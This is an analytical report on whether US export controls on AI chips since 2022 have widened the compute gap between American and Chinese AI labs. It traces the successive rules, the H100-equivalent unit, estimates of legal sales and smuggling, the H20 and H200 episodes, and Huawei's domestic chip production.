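# Whether US chip export controls have measurably widened the compute gap between US and Chinese AI labs

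## The restrictions since 2022 and the meaning of a compute gap

US export controls on AI chips, first issued in October 2022, require companies to get a licence from the US government before selling the most powerful ones to buyers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, and since 2022 it has tightened, loosened and again tightened them. American AI companies had more computing power than their Chinese rivals before the controls began, and they still do. It is harder to establish whether the controls widened that lead, partly because American companies bought enormous numbers of chips in the same years for reasons largely unrelated to China.

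Compute is the computing power available for training or running AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models use. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Training is the computation that produces a model, in which thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. A lab pays most of the cost of training before release, whereas the cost of inference rises with every user and every longer answer. Labs also need chips for experiments that never become products. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Sales*, calls the total quantity of chips a key factor in the field's ability to do research and to train and deploy models. A lab that cannot get enough chips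 has to train smaller models, try fewer ideas or serve fewer people.

### The rules and the chips Nvidia designed to fit them

The table lists the main US decisions on chips for China. The A100, H100, H200 and B200 are Nvidia chips for the world market, in order of release. The A800, H800 and H20 are versions that Nvidia made for China.

| Date | US decision | Chips barred or allowed |
|---|---|---|
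| 7 October 2022 | First controls, with chip thresholds in force from 21 October | Barred the A100 and H100; left the A800 and H800 legal |
| 17 October 2023 | Tighter thresholds | Barred the A800 and H800; left room for the H20 |
| 13 January 2025 | AI diffusion rule, with compliance due on 15 May | Extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world; China's access barely changed |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Stopped H20 sales |
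| 13 May 2025 | BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it | Left the older China controls in place |
| July and August 2025 | Government agreed to license the H20 | Reopened H20 sales, under licence |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announced an opening | Promised access to the H200 and AMD's MI325X, for a 25% fee |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing | Made the H200, the MI325X and weaker chips eligible; left the B200 barred |
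| 19 November 2026 | Rule on remote access | Required licences for chips in data centres abroad that rent substantial compute to Chinese companies |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by saying that China was using advanced computing for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. BIS said it wanted to limit China's access to the chips used in such systems, but it set no target for the size of the American lead.

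The rule applied to a chip only if it reached two thresholds at once. One concerned the speed of the chip's links to other chips, at 600 gigabytes per second. The other was a performance score:

score = bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

The performance threshold was a score of 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, just above the threshold. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the link threshold. The H100, at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, scores about 15,800. BIS reviewed most licence applications for both chips under a presumption of denial.

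The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to lower just one figure. It slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, left computing speed almost unchanged, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. Slower links do slow training, because chips must constantly exchange partial results and sit idle while they wait, but the effect was evidently modest. BIS came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to an explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

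In October 2023 BIS therefore dropped the link-speed test. According to CSET, a data-centre chip now needed a regular licence if it scored 4,800 or more, regardless of its link speed, or if it scored 1,600 or more and had a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, and is a rough proxy for how advanced the chip is. BIS added this measure to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of a restricted one. Removing the link-speed test was enough to bar the A800 and H800, because both already scored above 4,800, although Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported officials as saying that the density threshold would capture them.

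Nvidia had to reduce the arithmetic speed of its next design, the H20. Nvidia rates it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368 and, on a chip of about 814 square millimetres, a density of roughly 2.9. The H20 also fell below the 2023 rule's intermediate tier, which required an expedited licence for sales to China. One part of that tier began at a score of 2,400, just above the H20's, and the other began at 1,600 but covered only chips with a density of 3.2 or more. Neither test measured memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 very fast memory, which made it much better for inference than its score suggests.

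The diffusion rule of January 2025 matters less to China's direct purchases than its fame suggests, because it set up country tiers and worldwide licensing for chips that China already could not buy freely. Companies generally had to comply from 15 May, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Many accounts date the rescission to that announcement, but most of the rule remained in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026.

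In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and sales stopped. That summer the administration agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue. This reversal had little effect on estimates of supply. Epoch AI counts two periods in which Nvidia could legally sell its China-specific chips, from late 2022 to October 2023 and from about February 2024 to April 2025, and does not add a third for the H20 after the reversal.

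In December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip it sells worldwide, instead of requiring a weakened design. The law firm Pillsbury describes the terms as access to the H200 and MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the licensing procedure. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its performance score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800, the same as the H100's. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are exported.

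This opening has since closed in practice. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. She gave no reason. Beijing had by then imposed its own restrictions on H200 imports.

The latest rule concerns chips that never enter China. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

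### The H100-equivalent

A count of chips would treat an H20 and an H100 as equals. Most estimates of national compute therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e per chip = the chip's rated 8-bit operations per second ÷ those of one H100

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in this way in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a long estimate from a newsletter on China and technology, adopts the same method. ChinaTalk puts Chinese purchases of the H20 at 1,495,352 chips. The conversion runs as follows:

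- 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.1496, so one H20 is about 0.15 H100e.
- 1,495,352 × 0.1496 ≈ 224,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk's own figure, worked with less rounding, is 223,658. Nearly one and a half million chips shrink to the rated arithmetic of fewer than a quarter of a million H100s. (The long strings of digits come from models of Nvidia's revenue and give no idea of the real precision.)

The same division gives about 0.32 for both the A100 and the A800, which differ only in their links to other chips. The H800 counts as 1, like the H100. ChinaTalk puts Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5, and its figures imply about 0.77 for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip.

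These factors affect when the gap could have begun to widen. A Chinese lab that bought an H800 instead of an H100 in 2023 got a slower link speed but the same H100e. If the measured gap grew during the first year of controls, it must therefore have been because Chinese buyers received fewer chips or American buyers received more, not because the chips were weaker. From early 2024, Nvidia's legal chip for China was the H20, and a Chinese lab needed almost seven of them to match the rated arithmetic of one H100. The H200 removed that disadvantage where Washington granted a licence and Beijing let the chip in, but American labs had moved on to the B200 by then.

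A serious weakness of the unit is that it ignores memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software, all of which, ChinaTalk points out, affect what a chip can do. The problem is clearest in inference. To produce each new piece of text, a chip must read much of the model from its memory, and it often spends longer on reading than on arithmetic. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for this kind of work. If so, the H20 should have a factor of at least 1 for inference instead of 0.15, and a total in H100e understates the value of China's H20s to a company with many users by a factor of almost seven.

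But H100e can also understate the gap. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. Those with the newest chips, which China cannot legally buy, therefore gained more inference capacity than H100e reflects. H100e is a fair first measure of compute for training, but it measures inference capacity poorly.

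### Ratio, difference and share

Two people can agree on the unit, look at the same figures, and still disagree about whether the gap has widened. The numbers below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 300 |
| China | 20 | 75 |
| Rest of the world | 30 | 225 |
| Ratio of US to Chinese compute | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Difference between them | 80 | 225 |
| China's share of the world total | 13.3% | 12.5% |

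China's compute grew faster than America's, so the ratio of US to Chinese compute fell from 5 to 4. The absolute difference still nearly tripled because the United States started from a much larger base. China's share of the world total slipped because compute in the rest of the world grew faster than in either country.

The best of the three measures depends on the purpose. A ratio suits comparisons of training, where labs tend to ask how many times larger a rival's next model could be. The difference is closer to what matters for serving users, because each extra block of chips can serve roughly the same number of additional people. A share is the easiest to calculate from chip-sales data, but it needs care because China's share can fall even as the American lead shrinks. Here, "gap" means the ratio of US to Chinese compute unless the text specifies a difference or a share.

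The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule caps total shipments of a licensed product to China at 50% of the shipments of that product to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap keeps the ratio of US to Chinese shipments at 2 or more for each product, but it sets no fixed limit on the number of chips and does not count the newer chips that only the American side can buy.

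The compute gap also depends on whether we compare stocks, the chips held at a given date, or flows, the chips added during a period. Suppose that in year 3 of the invented example the United States adds 300 units and China, under a new restriction, adds only 25. The ratio of that year's flows is 12, but the stocks are now 600 and 100, so their ratio has risen only from 4 to 6. An effective restriction changes sales at once but changes the stock ratio slowly, as earlier purchases become a smaller share of the total.

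Chips already in China can delay the measurable effect of the controls. Earlier generations of chips were used to train leading models for roughly four years, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. On that pattern, an H800 that reached China in 2023 could still be helping to train models in 2027. CSET expected in 2023 that Chinese companies would at first fall back on stockpiles of earlier imports, which would also delay any visible effect. Published figures for chip stocks are biased because they are usually running totals of sales. ChinaTalk's figure, for example, does not subtract chips that have burned out.

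### Chips owned, located and used

A Chinese company can own chips in Malaysia, and an American cloud company can rent its chips there to a Chinese lab. Whether these chips count as Chinese depends on whether one classifies them by owner, location or user.

Another hypothetical case shows how much difference this can make. American companies own 100 units of compute. Of these, 90 are in the United States and serve American labs, and 10 are in Malaysia, where a Chinese lab rents them all. Chinese companies own and use 20 units, all in China.

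| Basis of the count | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 100 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Location | 90 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Use | 90 | 30 | 3.0 |

The gap fell from 5 to 3 without any chips moving. Use is the most relevant basis for comparing AI labs, because a lab can train a model on rented chips as well as on its own. It is also the hardest to observe, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers, whereas sales appear in company accounts and imports in customs records. Epoch AI keeps separate datasets on where chips are and who uses them. It estimates location from customs and production data, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute that leading developers use for research, training and inference from the compute that they own.

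The 2022 US chip controls depended on location: exporters needed a licence to send a listed chip to China. In 2023 BIS extended the controls to 43 more countries and began to consider ownership as well, so a company headquartered in China needed a licence even for a data centre elsewhere. CSET gave the example of an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, which the government would probably refuse a licence to receive an H100. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that BIS restated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, after some uncertainty over whether it had survived the retreat from the diffusion rule. Throughout this period Chinese labs could still rent chips, so a lab that could not buy an H100 for its own site in Singapore could pay someone else for time on one.

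The November 2026 rule is the first in the series to restrict use on a large scale. It requires a licence for chips that go to a data centre providing what the rule calls "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, too late to have shaped any existing estimate of the gap. For the four years before it, counting compute by location or ownership will tend to make the controls look more effective than counting it by use.

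A country's total compute also differs from the compute its AI labs have. Internet companies in both countries use AI chips to rank videos and choose advertisements, and a leading lab may hold only a small part of its country's stock. The gap between two particular labs can therefore be narrower or wider than the gap between their countries.

### Growth and cause

The claim that the controls have measurably widened the gap has two parts, and each needs its own test.

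One question is whether the gap grew. Showing that it did requires estimates for both countries at two or more dates, in the same unit and on the same basis of ownership, location or use. The change must also be larger than the uncertainty in the figures, which is a hard condition to meet here. ChinaTalk gives a 90% confidence range for China's total, and its upper end is more than two and a half times its lower end. If the uncertainty was similar at an earlier date, a rise in the ratio from 5 to 7 could easily result from errors in the estimates. Individual parts of the total, such as legal sales, are known much more precisely.

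The other question is whether the restrictions caused the growth. Answering it requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without them, because the gap can grow for other reasons and can shrink even when the restrictions are working. Suppose the ratio rose from 5 to 10 while the controls were in force. If American spending alone would have taken it to 9, the controls account for 1 of the 5 points. Now suppose the ratio fell from 5 to 4, but would have fallen to 2 if Chinese companies had been free to buy what they liked. The controls would have made the gap twice as wide as it would otherwise have been, even though it shrank.

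Other things changed at the same time as the rules. American companies raised their spending on data centres, Chinese demand for AI grew, and the 2022 rule restricted chip-making equipment as well as chips, which affected what Chinese factories could produce in place of Nvidia's products. Beijing's own import restrictions are the hardest factor to classify. When Beijing holds back H200s that Washington has licensed, the immediate cause of the shortage is Chinese policy. But AsiaOne reports that China restricts these imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and four years of American restrictions have given it a strong reason to do so. An analyst who attributes the missing H200s to Beijing will therefore find a smaller effect of US controls than one who treats Beijing's policy as a response to them, even if both use the same figures.

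## Chips sold legally to China and China's share of the world total

Legal sales are the best-documented part of China's compute because the sellers publish accounts. Chinese companies bought American AI chips faster in the two and a half years after October 2022 than before, measured in H100 equivalents. Their share of the world's AI compute still fell, because other buyers' purchases grew much faster. Most of the fall came after the second round of controls, in October 2023.

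### How Epoch AI turns revenue into chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely discloses how many chips it sold. Epoch AI therefore works out the number from the money:

chips sold = revenue from AI hardware × one model's share of that revenue ÷ that model's average price

Epoch AI takes the revenue from Nvidia's accounts, which list computing separately from networking equipment. It assumes that 95 to 99% of the computing revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. To split the revenue among chip models, it relies mostly on what Nvidia tells investors each quarter. Prices come from press reports and analysts, who disagree, so Epoch AI uses ranges, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024 and $10,000 to $15,000 for an H20. It runs the calculation many times with values drawn from ranges like these and reports the median result.

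Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025, the last full quarter of H20 sales. The midpoint of Epoch AI's price range for that year is about $11,400 per chip.

- $4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 404,000 chips.
- 404,000 × 0.1496 ≈ 60,000 H100e.

China's purchases are easiest to estimate for the H20, because Nvidia designed the chip for China and disclosed some of the revenue from it. Epoch AI counts every H20 as sold to China, although one customer outside China bought about $500 million of them. Nvidia never published revenue for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI estimates how many China bought from the country's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, which was 19% while those chips were legal. The A100 is the hardest to estimate because Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere. Epoch AI can say only that Chinese customers probably bought 10% to 20% of A100s before the controls.

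One good check on Epoch AI's model comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, errors of 8% and 15%. These errors are tolerable here because the changes in China's share are several times larger.

### Why one count gives China 5% and another 10%

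Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had decreased over time. Google owned about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million H100s, which implies a world total of roughly 20 million H100 equivalents.

The Chinese figure can be rebuilt from its parts. Epoch AI puts official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 at about 400,000 H100e. ChinaTalk adds about 22,000 for AMD's China-specific chip, the MI308X, and 700,000 for Huawei's chips. The sum is about 1.12 million, or 5.6% of the world total of 20 million. American chips bought legally make up only about two percentage points of that share.

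Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a second count, which combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. By this count, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

Customs records give the value of the servers that cross a border, and often their number, but the same trade code covers AI servers and ordinary ones. Dividing value by number gives an average price, which helps to tell them apart. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, uses this method and finds that servers reaching China from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. It also explains that two countries' records of the same trade can differ because China records where a product was made, whereas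 Taiwan records where it sends the product. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China lists an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan lists an export to Malaysia.

Smuggled chips probably account for most of the difference between 5% and 10%. The ownership count leaves them out, but import records can include some. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100e, to the ownership count would raise China's share from 5.6% to almost 9%. The ownership count also omits chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei, which would add about one more percentage point based on ChinaTalk's figures.

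That brings the total very close to 10%, although the match is partly luck because the smuggling estimate is so uncertain. The two counts also cover different periods, since the ownership figure stops at the end of 2025 and Epoch AI published the customs figure in October 2026. One difference works in the opposite direction, because a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia count toward China's share by ownership but not by location.

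The US has about 7 times as much compute as China when counted by location, and about 13 times as much when counted by ownership, even including only the five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Those five together held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

The ownership data are more useful for showing the direction of change. Epoch AI estimates that those five companies' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. That increase alone would have raised the ratio of their share to China's by an eighth, and the ratio rose by more because China's share fell. The gap therefore grew on this measure, though it excludes smuggled and rented chips, which both became more important to Chinese companies over the same period.

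### Purchases under each set of rules

ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips Chinese customers legally bought from American companies while each set of rules was in force. The table shows these totals as yearly rates.

| Period | Main chips on sale | Bought in the period (H100e) | Yearly rate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 63,000 | 27,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 155,000 | 155,000 |
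| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20, MI308X | 245,000 | 163,000 |
| April 2025 to January 2026 | None | Almost none | Almost none |

The first rate is the least certain. ChinaTalk describes the 63,000 chips as about two years of purchases, but Epoch AI's Nvidia data begin only in 2022. If Chinese customers had bought them all in the first nine months of 2022, the yearly rate would have been about 80,000. Purchases would still have nearly doubled in the first year of controls.

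The third rate is an average over 18 months, and Nvidia had no approved chip to sell China for the first four of them. Over the roughly 14 months when H20s were on sale, the rate was about 200,000 a year. By either figure, Chinese purchases grew slowly after October 2023, while worldwide sales boomed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that it grew even faster in 2023. If Chinese purchases had grown 2.5-fold a year from their level of 155,000, they would have averaged roughly 490,000 a year in the H20 period, three times what ChinaTalk counts.

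Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Working backwards at that rate from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 gives a rough world total for each date on which the rules changed, which can be used to estimate how China's share changed.

| Date | Bought legally by China to date (H100e) | World total (H100e) | China's legal purchases as a share |
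|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 63,000 | 0.4 million | 15% |
| October 2023 | 218,000 | 1.5 million | 15% |
| April 2025 | 463,000 | 8.6 million | 5% |
| End of 2025 | 463,000 | 20 million | 2% |

These percentages are approximate, especially the early ones, because growth was not constant, but the pattern is clear enough. China's stock of legally bought American chips more than tripled in the first year of controls, and its share of the world total held steady. Over the next 18 months the stock more than doubled, but the share fell by about two-thirds.

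ChinaTalk's 90% range for all legal purchases is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. The range is this wide mainly because nobody knows how many A100s went to China. Even the upper end would be less than 3% of the world total at the end of 2025. It would also imply more purchases before October 2022, and so a steeper fall.

### The H20

Analysts cited by Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. The H20 brought in about 13% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue over the period when the company could sell it, not far below the 19% in the year of the A800 and H800. China therefore remained an important customer by revenue.

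The H20 gave Chinese buyers much less arithmetic performance per dollar than an H100 would have. According to Epoch AI, a typical H20 cost about $12,200 in 2024 and supplied 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e), while a typical H100 cost about $28,200.

- H20: $12,200 ÷ 0.1496 ≈ $82,000 per H100e.
- H100: $28,200 per H100e.

A Chinese buyer therefore paid almost three times as much as an American one for the same rated computing power, though part of the price was for the H20's fast memory. The earlier H800 cost about the same as the H100 and computed just as fast, so in the year to October 2023, when China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue, it received roughly 19% of the computing power Nvidia sold. In the H20 period, China accounted for 13% of revenue and received about 5% of the computing power.

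About six points of that 14-percentage-point fall came from the drop in China's share of spending, which could have many causes, including the American investment boom. The other eight came from the weakness of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2023 rule. Those eight points are the most direct evidence in the sales data that a particular restriction widened the gap.

China's legally purchased chips fell from 5% of the world total in April 2025 to 2% at the end of the year, and the licence requirement imposed that April accounts for about a third of the fall. If Chinese companies had kept buying 60,000 H100e of H20s every quarter until the end of the year, they would have added about 170,000 H100e. Their share would still have fallen to about 3%, because buyers elsewhere were installing Blackwell chips with about 17 times the H20's rated arithmetic performance.

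Washington's offer to license the H20 that summer did not restore the trade, at least by Epoch AI's measure. Epoch AI notes that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China by the end of 2025. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*, quote an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research who gives Nvidia 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Both claims can be true if the analyst is measuring spending, because the H20 was so expensive for the computing power it provided.

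### The H200 and Beijing's import curbs

The H200 counts as one full H100e, so it should have let Chinese buyers stop paying triple for computing power. Under the arrangement Huang and President Trump negotiated, Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect its 25%, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia received its first licences early in the year, but Epoch AI notes it had shipped nothing under them by the end of its January quarter.

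The Chinese government then became the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported on 6 November, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but Beijing, wary of relying on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. Kok and colleagues add that Beijing had urged companies to use Chinese chips instead.

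The policy was not a complete ban. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s in recent months, which suggests that tens of thousands got through. The Institute for Progress (IFP) had partly anticipated the policy. During an earlier debate over selling China a Blackwell chip, it argued that Beijing would probably protect demand for Huawei and other domestic suppliers, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

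Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October, AsiaOne reported. Kress, the company's interim chief executive, disclosed the figure on 17 November when she announced the halt to shipments. Nvidia left licensed Hopper sales to China out of its forecast for the following quarter. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but two days later Kok and colleagues still described access to Nvidia's chips inside China as uncertain.

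If nearly all of that $2.4 billion came from H200s, at the $22,000 to $30,000 that Epoch AI assumes for such chips in 2025, Nvidia sold China between 80,000 and 110,000 of them in three months. That would exceed the last big quarter of H20 sales, which came to about 60,000 H100e. But a chip that Nvidia has sold may not have reached a Chinese lab, because Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chip may then sit in a warehouse.

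The revenue also seems too low to account for the Hong Kong stockpile. At the same prices, 600,000 H200s would cost $13 billion to $18 billion, so the quarter's sales can account for at most about a fifth of them. Nvidia may have sold the others earlier in 2026 or may not yet have recorded them as sales. The figure of 600,000, which comes from two anonymous people, may also be too high.

If it is right, Beijing is holding back more computing power than American companies had legally sold to China up to 2025. Approval would more than double the mainland's stock of legally bought American compute but would narrow the gap with the United States much less. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100e of those chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The whole Hong Kong stockpile equals about four weeks of those shipments.

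Sales of H200s to China could also reduce the supply of chips to American customers. IFP points out that making a chip for China may use factory capacity that would otherwise have produced a comparable or better chip for an American customer. The January rule forbids exports that delay American orders, but IFP says the rule provides no method for judging whether an export causes a delay.

### A forecast for 2026 and the outcome

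Early in 2026, it was reasonable to expect the H200 to greatly increase China's chip supply. One forecast from that time had Chinese buyers acquiring the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s (an upgraded B200) during the year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. H200s would make up about 60% of this and Huawei's chips about 25%, and the rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories made illegally through intermediaries. The forecast excluded rented chips.

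If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100e, as a B200 is, the forecast implied about 480,000 H200s. The reported stockpile suggests that this was a fair or even low guess of how many Nvidia would send, but it was far above the number Beijing would let in. If 50,000 to 100,000 H200s have reached mainland companies and the rest of the forecast came true, H200s would make up only 14% to 24% of China's new compute. The total would be 148,000 to 168,000 B300-equivalents, around the very bottom of the forecast range.

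The compute gap has been much worse for China in 2026 than the relaxation of American rules suggested it would be. Legal sales figures have also become harder to interpret. Until April 2025 they were a fairly good guide to what Washington allowed, because Chinese companies bought large amounts of whatever Nvidia could sell them. In 2026 they depend at least as much on what Beijing allows.

### The missing years before 2022

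A fall in China's share after the controls began would be weaker evidence of their effect if the share had already been falling, for example because American cloud companies had been outspending Chinese ones for years. Epoch AI's sales estimates can hardly test this. They start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other chip designers, so they cover only nine months before the first controls, and only for Nvidia.

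The staggered start also distorts the trend after 2022. The world total omits Google's chips before 2023, and Google uses most of its chips itself or rents them out from its own data centres, so the early total is missing a large American owner. This makes China's early share look too high and its fall too steep. Omitting Huawei's chips before 2024 has the opposite effect, but probably a smaller one, because ChinaTalk dates production of Huawei's two main AI chips only from the first quarter of that year.

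Counting only Nvidia's chips avoids the problem of changing coverage. Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of its A100s before the controls, about 19% of the compute it sold in the year of the A800 and H800, and about 5% in the H20 period. For 2025 the share is around 1%, because China could legally buy only H20s, for less than four months, while Nvidia's total compute sales rose to almost three times their 2024 level, as Epoch AI estimates.

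The starting range of 10% to 20% is too wide to show whether China's share was rising or falling in 2022. But the share shows no sign of falling in the first year of controls, when Nvidia's chips for China were nearly as good as its others, and it fell sharply as soon as the H20 replaced them. An older trend could explain this only if it had no visible effect until October 2023. The American boom is a more serious rival explanation because it accelerated at about the same time. Nvidia's computing revenue rose from $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024 to $102.3 billion in the next. The boom can explain why China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell, but not why each dollar that Chinese companies spent bought about a third as much computing power.

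## Chips made in China

Chips from Chinese designers now supply nearly twice as much of China's computing power as chips bought legally from American companies, by ChinaTalk's estimate. In April 2026 it put the Chinese-designed total at about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of that, with 202,000 from 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 499,000 from 650,000 of the more powerful Ascend 910C. Nine other companies account for about 200,000, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head (70,500), Cambricon (44,000), Hygon (26,600) and Baidu's Kunlunxin (25,800).

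Huawei designed the Ascend chips, but much of their silicon and most of their fast memory came from Taiwan and South Korea. Huawei got these parts by stockpiling before the export rules changed or by evading the rules, so past output is a poor guide to how much Chinese factories can produce each year.

### From die to finished system

An AI chip starts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A factory prints many dies on a wafer and cuts them apart. A packaging plant then mounts one or more logic dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data, on a base layer with thousands of fine wires. Huawei links hundreds of these packages into one system. US controls restrict die production and memory supply much more than packaging or system building.

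To make chips in China, Huawei relies on SMIC, the country's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). The advanced lithography machines that print the finest circuits come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML, and US and allied controls keep the best of them out of China. SMIC uses older machines and prints each fine layer in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. In a 2026 study of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. SMIC also loses more dies to defects. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields (the share of dies that work) below 50% at SMIC, compared with 90% at TSMC.

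Part of this handicap predates October 2022. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that the first Trump administration began the equipment restrictions.

US rules also bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Chinese companies such as Huawei, but Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through a proxy company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Analysts uncovered the scheme when they found that the die in a Huawei Ascend 910B matched those TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped the shipments, reported the matter to the authorities and says it complied with the rules. Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that an investigation could cost TSMC more than $1 billion in fines.

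They put the number of dies that reached Huawei's proxies at over 2 million, while McGuire says nearly 3 million in 2023 and 2024. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count needed:

600,000 + 2 × 650,000 = 1.9 million dies

If packaging ruins a fifth of the dies, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei needed about 2.4 million. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied most or even all of the Ascends in the count. McGuire also suspects this, because Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has less rated computing power than the 910C. The TSMC dies cost at most $250 each, which also suggests that Huawei lacked access to a good foundry rather than money.

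The weaker 950 makes sense for a company that has to rely on SMIC. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a defect rate at which 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies would work. At the same rate, 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Each wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so switching from 665 to 400 square millimetres would more than triple the number of working dies per wafer. In exchange, Huawei accepted a chip with about two-thirds of the 910C's rated performance.

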